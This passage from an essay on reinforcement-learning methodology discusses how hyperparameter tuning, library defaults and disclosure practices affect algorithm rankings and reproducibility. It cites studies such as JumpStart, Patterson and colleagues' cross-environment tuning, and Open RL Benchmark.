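*JumpStart* found a similar reversal between two algorithms, IQL and BCQ. It first ran the original implementations with the recommended settings, or with those published for the most similar dataset. After it tuned both algorithms on the same 49 datasets, IQL overtook BCQ. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, often came near the bottom of an earlier comparison that used uniform code for every method, but it finished around the middle of *JumpStart*'s robotics and navigation ranking after tuning. The two studies used different versions of the datasets, so tuning may not explain the whole change. Still, QMIX recovered similarly when Hu and colleagues retuned it.

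### Equal effort instead of equal values

Another defence of fixed settings is that consistency matters more than the best possible score. A method that needs fresh tuning on every task is hard to use, and a table of individually tuned scores hides that. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning*, turn this view into a procedure:

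1. Run each algorithm a few times with every candidate setting on every task.
2. Convert each score to the share of all runs on that task that did worse.
3. Choose the one setting per algorithm with the best average across tasks.
4. Rerun that setting many times on every task and report those scores.

They tested it on four algorithms and six small tasks, with 250 runs of every setting as the reference. They then simulated 10,000 papers that tuned each task separately with fewer runs, and counted how often those papers ranked the algorithms in the wrong order.

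| Task | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cart-pole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

With their procedure, three runs per setting were enough to choose hyperparameters that gave the correct overall ranking in all 10,000 simulations. This result makes the procedure look slightly better than it is, because it only had to get one ranking right across six tasks and its final step used 250 runs. Its results on individual tasks were less reliable.

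A version of DQN with a different loss function looked dependable when tuned separately for each task, but with one setting for all six tasks, it did worse than random play on Cliff World and Lunar Lander. Tuning on only two of the tasks and testing on all six gave very unstable rankings, even with 100 runs per setting. Atari researchers do something similar when they tune on a handful of games.

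Patterson and colleagues let each algorithm have its own settings but choose them all the same way. This seems fairer than making every algorithm share the same values, because it limits the designer's influence without forcing one method to run on another's settings. However, Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that no single set of hyperparameters will do well on every game, so a user with one fixed task may reasonably care more about the best tuned score.

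An inherited default can also make little difference. DDPG explores by adding random noise to its actions, and the original version used noise that is correlated from one step to the next. Later researchers switched to independent noise and said it made no difference, but published no evidence. Patterson and colleagues compared the two on 28 control tasks, choosing from 36 settings and then running the chosen one 30 times per task. They found no meaningful difference on average, so the choice of noise doesn't undermine the overall conclusions of papers that used either type.

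Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu found in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) that the best settings can depend strongly on the seeds used for tuning, so a team can overfit to those seeds. They recommend separate seeds for tuning and testing. In their experiments, automated search often beat hand-tuning and used less compute, which weakens the excuse that tuning baselines takes too much compute.

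Compute is often better used to test more settings than more seeds. *JumpStart* compared the two in 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, and settings caused more variation than seeds in 92% of them. Most of the improvement from tuning came within 25 to 50 trials. On robotics and navigation tasks, however, the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle than their scores, so a team that stops tuning once its scores level off could publish the wrong ranking.

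### Better defaults

If researchers will use defaults anyway, libraries could provide better ones. *JumpStart* pooled the best 10% of trials for each algorithm and environment and used the median of each numerical hyperparameter as its new default. It tested six algorithms on 25 environments that were not used to choose the values. The scores below are averages of the middle half of results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 matches the policy that produced the recordings.

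| Settings | Score |
|---|---|
| Existing library defaults | 0.47 |
| New defaults | 0.70 |
| Full tuning for each environment | 0.93 |

The new defaults gave half the benefit of full tuning without any trials on the new environment. The library's existing defaults look poor by comparison. For each hyperparameter, the team found the range containing most of the good values. The existing default fell inside that range 33% to 63% of the time, depending on the algorithm, compared with 52% to 63% for a value drawn at random from the search range and 61% to 83% for the new defaults.

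Better defaults would reduce the errors in careless comparisons, but the gap of 0.23 between them and full tuning is still large enough to change how methods rank. JumpStart presents its defaults as starting points that don't replace tuning when accuracy matters. Changing a library's defaults would also create another version difference to report.

### What disclosure would have caught

Each of the usual remedies deals with a different part of the problem. The table matches them to cases from earlier sections.

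| Measure | Would have caught | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Conference checklist | A reward-scaling trick that authors knew about and left out | Any value the authors never noticed |
| Pointer to a fixed version of the configuration files | The clip range behind "the defaults of verl's GRPO recipe" | Overrides typed at launch |
| One file for all defaults | The warehouse team's forgotten file | The episode limit registered with an environment |
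| Tracked runs | The change in DQN's warm-up between library versions | A poor baseline setting that nobody questions |
| Saved effective configuration | The longer Gym episodes behind the Atlantis, Double Dunk and Tennis gaps | The hospital robot's collision penalty, which the code ignored |
| Refusal to run without a value | The unset reasoning flag in the Greek study | Any setting missing from the required list |

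The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has asked authors to complete a reproducibility checklist since 2019. Wijesundara, Baisero and colleagues (2026) include theirs in *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, and answer "Yes" to the questions on reproducibility, open code and experimental details. Their appendix gives the search ranges, fixed hyperparameters and training lengths, and the final tuned values are in the supplementary files. The checklist's guidelines allow authors to provide the full details with the code, in an appendix or as supplementary material. Under the guidelines, authors should also provide the exact command to run and scripts that reproduce the baselines, where hidden defaults are easiest to overlook.

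The paper discloses enough about its tuning for a reader to question the comparison, which a statement like "we tuned all methods" would not allow. The new method got 80 tuning trials per task and the two standard baselines got 40 each, because the new method has two trust-region limits to tune and the baselines have one. The extra trials could explain part of its lead. The paper partly addresses this by also testing versions of the baselines with two limits and 80 trials. On the two tasks tested, the new method still learned better or more steadily. JumpStart recommends that every paper report its search ranges, search method, number of trials and rule for picking the winner.

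The warehouse team would also have answered "Yes" in good faith. Measures that don't depend on what the authors know or remember are stronger.

*Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) describes a public collection of nearly 25,000 tracked training runs. Each run comes with its full hyperparameters, the frozen versions of its libraries, and the exact command, including the seed. The records also include values that change during training, such as a falling learning rate. For runs from the CleanRL library, a tool prints the commands that rebuild the software environment, download the code and repeat the run.

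These records make it easier to test details that papers seldom mention, such as how PPO computes the targets for its value function. The code normally uses a mixture of short and long returns. Huang and colleagues retrieved the code and commands of existing Stable-Baselines3 runs, switched the targets to full returns and trained three agents on each of 15 tasks. The change lowered scores on Atari and made little difference on the simulated robots and other control tasks. Three runs per task is few, but the team could compare against the original runs without repeating them.

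The collection's libraries measure and name things differently, and its runs have no version history of their own. Reusing old runs as baselines also carries their settings into new comparisons. JumpStart warns against copying scores unless the environment version, wrappers and evaluation rules all match. Researchers can at least check for a match when a run is tracked.

Keeping all defaults in a single file, as Dopamine does, makes them easy to find, but it doesn't make the values good, and the file can't contain values that the library sets by itself. Saving the effective configuration covers more, provided the program records each value where it uses it instead of just copying the configuration files. Publishing the raw record of each run, as the rollout cards of Masters and colleagues would, also helps when the scoring is at fault.

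A programmer can prevent the mistake by removing the default, so that the program stops with an error until someone supplies a value. Stable-Baselines3 already does this for PPO's policy and environment. The same approach suits any value that determines which experiment is run, such as whether a language model reasons before answering, whether a time limit counts as a real ending, or which attacker a network defender faces. In the Greek study, an immediate error would have replaced four hours of wrong output.

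Requiring researchers to set every parameter explicitly would be a nuisance. They would paste all 26 of PPO's arguments from an example, and the example's values would become the new defaults. Limiting the rule to the few values that determine which experiment runs keeps the burden small. Someone may still paste the wrong value, but it will be in the launch script, where a colleague or reviewer can see it.
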